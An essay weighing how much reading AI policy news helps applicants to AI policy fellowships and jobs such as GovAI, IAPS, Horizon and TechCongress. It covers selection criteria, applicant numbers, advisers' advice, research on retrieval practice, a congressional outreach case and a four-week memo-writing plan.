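GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, the call for a three-month research fellowship in London, lists four qualities the institute looks for. The first is quality of work, meaning clear, insightful and even-handed research. The second is relevant expertise, which can take many forms and doesn't require a particular degree. The third is judgement, which GovAI describes as the ability to choose between research directions and a sense of which ones are feasible. The fourth is team fit, which includes openness to feedback and a serious interest in the field.

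Candidates at GovAI first submit a written application, and those who do well take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. They then do a paid work test made up of tasks like those in the job, followed by an interview and reference checks. Background reading won't help with abstract reasoning and will hardly change what a referee says. It could help in the written application and the interview, where a candidate who knows the current policy questions can be specific. Its value in the work test depends on the task, which GovAI doesn't describe. If candidates are given all the documents, their results will depend mostly on reasoning and writing, but if they have to give a view on a current proposal, those who already know it will have an advantage.

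Of the four qualities, reading probably improves judgement most, because it is hard to tell that a question is neglected without knowing what other people have written about it. But GovAI's fellows spend their first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a project, so the institute evidently doesn't expect them to know the whole field when they arrive.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives reading more weight. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* calls interest and fluency in IAPS's AI topics "a key part of the selection process" and encourages applicants to look at its research. The main criterion is still good judgement, together with an aptitude for understanding what AI will mean for society. Applicants who pass the first round do a written task and a short recorded interview, then a live interview. Someone with ten hours to prepare should probably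 spend most of them on IAPS's reports about chip export controls and verification, and only a little on general newsletters.

*Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (Binghamton University, 2026) contains Horizon's call for its 2027 fellowship. Horizon wants applicants to have expertise in a technology, which they can show through "deep self-study", coursework, jobs, research projects or policy writing. It doesn't require policy experience. From January to March it teaches fellows how the federal government works and how to write memos, which is much of what a newcomer would hope to learn from notices and hearings. Being conversant in policy may matter more in April and May, when fellows have to win an offer from a congressional office, agency or think tank. Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation, and nearly all of its fellows find a place.

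TechCongress also teaches its fellows about Congress after it has chosen them. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* lists selection criteria that include technical ability, professional achievements and "tech-translation", which means explaining technology to people without a technical background. Applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo. Policy reading is most clearly useful for the memo, since an applicant who doesn't know what Congress is considering could easily recommend something that is already in a bill. But Khan (2026), the programme's recruiter, wrote in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many fellows arrive without any government experience, and that this often gives them an advantage because they approach problems differently.

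Khan also said that AI can help applicants brainstorm and edit their essays, especially the memo, but that reviewers notice when it has written large parts of an application. TechCongress reminds applicants that they all have access to the same models. A detail from a docket or from an answer at a hearing might therefore make a memo stand out, though TechCongress doesn't say it looks for this.

### How many people apply

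The best published figures are a few years old. TechCongress' *The Selections Process for our June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellowship* reports more than 200 applications, with typically 35 to 40 people interviewed in the first round and 15 to 20 in the second. At least four in five applicants therefore never reached an interview. They were judged only on their essays, memo and résumé, so any fluency they could have shown in conversation didn't help them.

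More recent figures give the number of places but not the number of applicants. TechCongress placed 15 fellows in January 2026, and IAPS expects to choose up to 45 for spring 2027. GovAI's Washington fellowship has cohorts of about 20, according to GovAI's list of openings. Competition has probably increased since 2023. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, reports 9.5 times as many applications to its seasonal research fellowship as in 2024. Applications to most other programmes probably haven't grown that fast, but the 2023 odds may now be optimistic.

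With this many applicants, knowing the news is unlikely to set anyone apart, because most serious candidates can read the same free newsletters, though being uninformed could still count against someone. The reading matters even less for jobs outside research and policy analysis. GovAI includes operations staff, communications staff and programme managers among the people the field most needs, and candidates for those jobs will usually gain more from showing they have run something well.

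### What advisers rank above reading

In its 2026 review of US government work, 80,000 Hours advises people who need career capital to write publicly about AI policy, meet people in the field and get credentials that show they know about AI. These credentials can be jobs at AI companies, technical degrees, research, courses or fellowships. 80,000 Hours doesn't list reading among these steps, but elsewhere in the review it advises people to keep up with current conversations because offices and staff change so quickly.

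80,000 Hours puts particular weight on contacts. Someone trying to enter a new part of Washington may well have 20 to 30 informal conversations to ask people about their work. At half an hour each, that is 10 to 15 hours, not counting the time it takes to arrange them. It also suggests working on an election campaign, because a winning candidate may hire campaign workers as congressional staff.

Brundage (2024), who managed a policy research team at OpenAI at the time, put more emphasis on writing. He called written output "in some sense the currency of AI policy", and said that no formal credential would assure him that a person would add value. He recommended supplementing longer papers with short, informal pieces, such as a comment on a recent paper or a conference summary, because these bring feedback sooner. He also had the impression that many junior researchers applied for each job,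 while organisations struggled to find senior people who could work independently and mentor others.

Brundage values some of what reading provides. He lists fluency in jargon and knowing who is working on what among the skills that make someone "technical", and he thinks a person who starts from zero in any of these will gain a lot from the basics. But he puts more stress on trying AI systems directly. He also warns that people gradually learn less from reading about AI policy because so much of it is repetitive. An experienced reader may still skim a paper to find out who knows what, or how another discipline frames a problem. He adds that a person who reads only what everyone else reads will end up saying the same things.

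At least for fellowships, the case for writing is stronger than the case for contacts, because GovAI, IAPS, Horizon and TechCongress all test writing directly by asking for written work. TechCongress removes names from applications in the first round, so knowing someone there should make little difference at that stage. Contacts matter more once a fellow is looking for an office to join, and for ordinary government jobs, where people often make decisions through informal conversations. Nobody has tested either the advice to network or the advice to read.

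Reading also makes the other activities go better. Brundage tells people to do their homework before they contact someone, out of respect for that person's time. A newcomer who spends the first ten minutes of a half-hour conversation asking what CAISI does has used a third of it on something she could have looked up. Reading helps with writing too, since a memo recommending that Congress create an office to evaluate AI models will not impress anyone who knows that the Commerce Department already has one. 80,000 Hours says that in government jobs, some grounding at the start helps people earn trust and avoid mistakes.

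A few hours of reading before a conversation or a draft are probably worth the time, but a third month of reading newsletters without having written anything probably isn't.

### How much of it a reader remembers

Reading helps in an interview only if the applicant remembers it. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), by psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, found that rereading helps people remember material for a few minutes but works poorly after a week.

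In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates studied two short prose passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, each a little over 250 words long. They studied both for seven minutes. They then spent another seven minutes rereading one passage, and for the other they wrote down everything they could remember, without seeing the text again or getting any feedback. Different groups took a final recall test after five minutes, two days or a week:

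| Delay before the final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after self-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 81% | 75% |
| Two days | 54% | 68% |
| One week | 42% | 56% |

The contrast was sharper in the second experiment, which had 180 students. One group studied a passage for four five-minute periods. Another studied it for one period and tried to recall it in the other three. A week later, the first group remembered 40% of the passage and the second 61%, even though the first had read it about four times as often. Just after studying, the students who had only reread the passage were the most confident about how much they would remember.

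Someone who follows a bill through four newsletters is much like the students who reread. Each account makes the bill more familiar, and it's easy to mistake that familiarity for being able to explain it. The reader can avoid this mistake by closing the page, writing down what the bill would do and who opposes it, and then checking.

Applying the results to policy news is an inference. The students learned short passages that didn't change, and the researchers counted how many ideas they could recall. An interviewer is more likely to ask what a candidate thinks of a proposal than what its provisions are. Recall also matters much less for a memo written at home with the documents open. The experiments are a good reason to change how one reads, but they can't show that an employer will notice the difference.

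### From a request for comments to congressional offices

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a detailed account that connects an official notice to work in Washington. In it, Orpheus and hath discuss what Orpheus did in the spring of 2023. Orpheus started working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, that March and helped it answer a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The work raised questions about who should oversee advanced AI and what information they would need, and Orpheus began to wonder how people in government would react to the ideas.

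Orpheus first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to congressional staff. One prominent person advised against the trip, but CAIS approved it. Orpheus then sent technology policy staffers a short email that mentioned CAIS and the NTIA response. The email led to 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. Some staffers shared drafts their offices were working on or introduced Orpheus to colleagues, and two of the introductions were to members of Congress.

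Orpheus prepared by reading books about Congress, talking to people who had dealt with policymakers, rehearsing meetings with them and asking for blunt feedback. Newsletters were not the main reading. Many of the staffers' questions were basic, such as what a large language model is. Staffers also often asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus didn't have. The written response to NTIA was more than 20 pages long, and Orpheus later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus began bringing a printed one-page summary and regretted not doing so from the start.

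The case makes it plausible that answering an official request can give someone a reason to contact offices and something specific to discuss. It can't show that doing so leads to a job, because Orpheus already had one. The email also named an established organisation, and a student writing from a personal address might have had far fewer replies. The timing was unusually good too, because staffers in mid-2023 wanted to learn about AI and often hadn't formed a view. As of late 2026, several of them are working on detailed bills. In a later note, Orpheus said that just telling officials AI matters for security had become less useful, and recommended bringing memos with specific requests for specific agencies. People are also more likely to write up a trip that went well than one that got few replies.

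### A four-week plan

The following untested plan illustrates how someone might apply this advice in five hours a week. It uses the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic as its subject and ends with a one-page memo to a member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee on whether Congress should make Commerce publish its reasons when it restricts an AI model by letter.

| Week | Reading and watching | Writing and talking |
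|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours: the June executive order, a law firm's analysis of the letter, and one newsletter's account | 2 hours: write down from memory what the order and the letter did, check it, and list open questions |
| 2 | 3 hours: Kessler's written testimony and the questions about Anthropic from the July hearing | 2 hours: summarise from memory where he and the members disagreed, then check |
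| 3 | 1 hour: find the answer to whatever is blocking the draft | 4 hours: write the memo, cut it to a page, and ask two people for a conversation |
| 4 | None | 5 hours: hold the conversations, ask for criticism of the memo, revise it and publish or send it |

Only seven of the 20 hours go on reading and watching. The memo should open with a recommendation to the member, then give the arguments for it and the best objection. Here the objection might be that publishing the reasons would reveal a model's weaknesses to attackers. If readers say a member's staff would already know everything in the memo, that is also useful, because it suggests the writer needs a narrower question.

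If an agency has an open request for information on a subject the newcomer knows, a public comment can replace the memo, but it has to be finished by the agency's deadline. A four-week plan would have fitted OSTP's 31-day request only if it began within a few days of publication, while CAISI's 60-day request would have left more time. Commenters don't have to answer every question, and one well-supported answer about something they have worked with is better than opinions on all 24.

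GovAI's U.S. AI Policy Program asks for the same five hours a week but lasts 12 weeks. Participants spend three hours a week reading on their own and two in evening sessions with other professionals, where they can question experts. That comes to 36 hours of reading and 24 of discussion. The free programme is for people who already work on policy in government or think tanks, so it isn't evidence of whether reading gets people hired. Its design suggests that GovAI thinks even working professionals need about 60 hours to understand the field, with two-fifths of that spent on discussion. A newcomer working alone would miss most of that discussion, and two conversations in week four wouldn't make up for it. A friend who follows the same plan and argues the other side would help.

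Twenty hours over four weeks is well within the month or so of unfunded independent work that 80,000 Hours considers reasonable. But a newcomer who has had no encouraging feedback after two or three memos should try something else rather than start another. That might be work in a team, where some people do their best work. 80,000 Hours suggests applying for many relevant jobs, since how far an application gets is better evidence of a person's qualifications than guessing. Brundage likewise tells people to "just apply" and not to take the listed requirements too literally.
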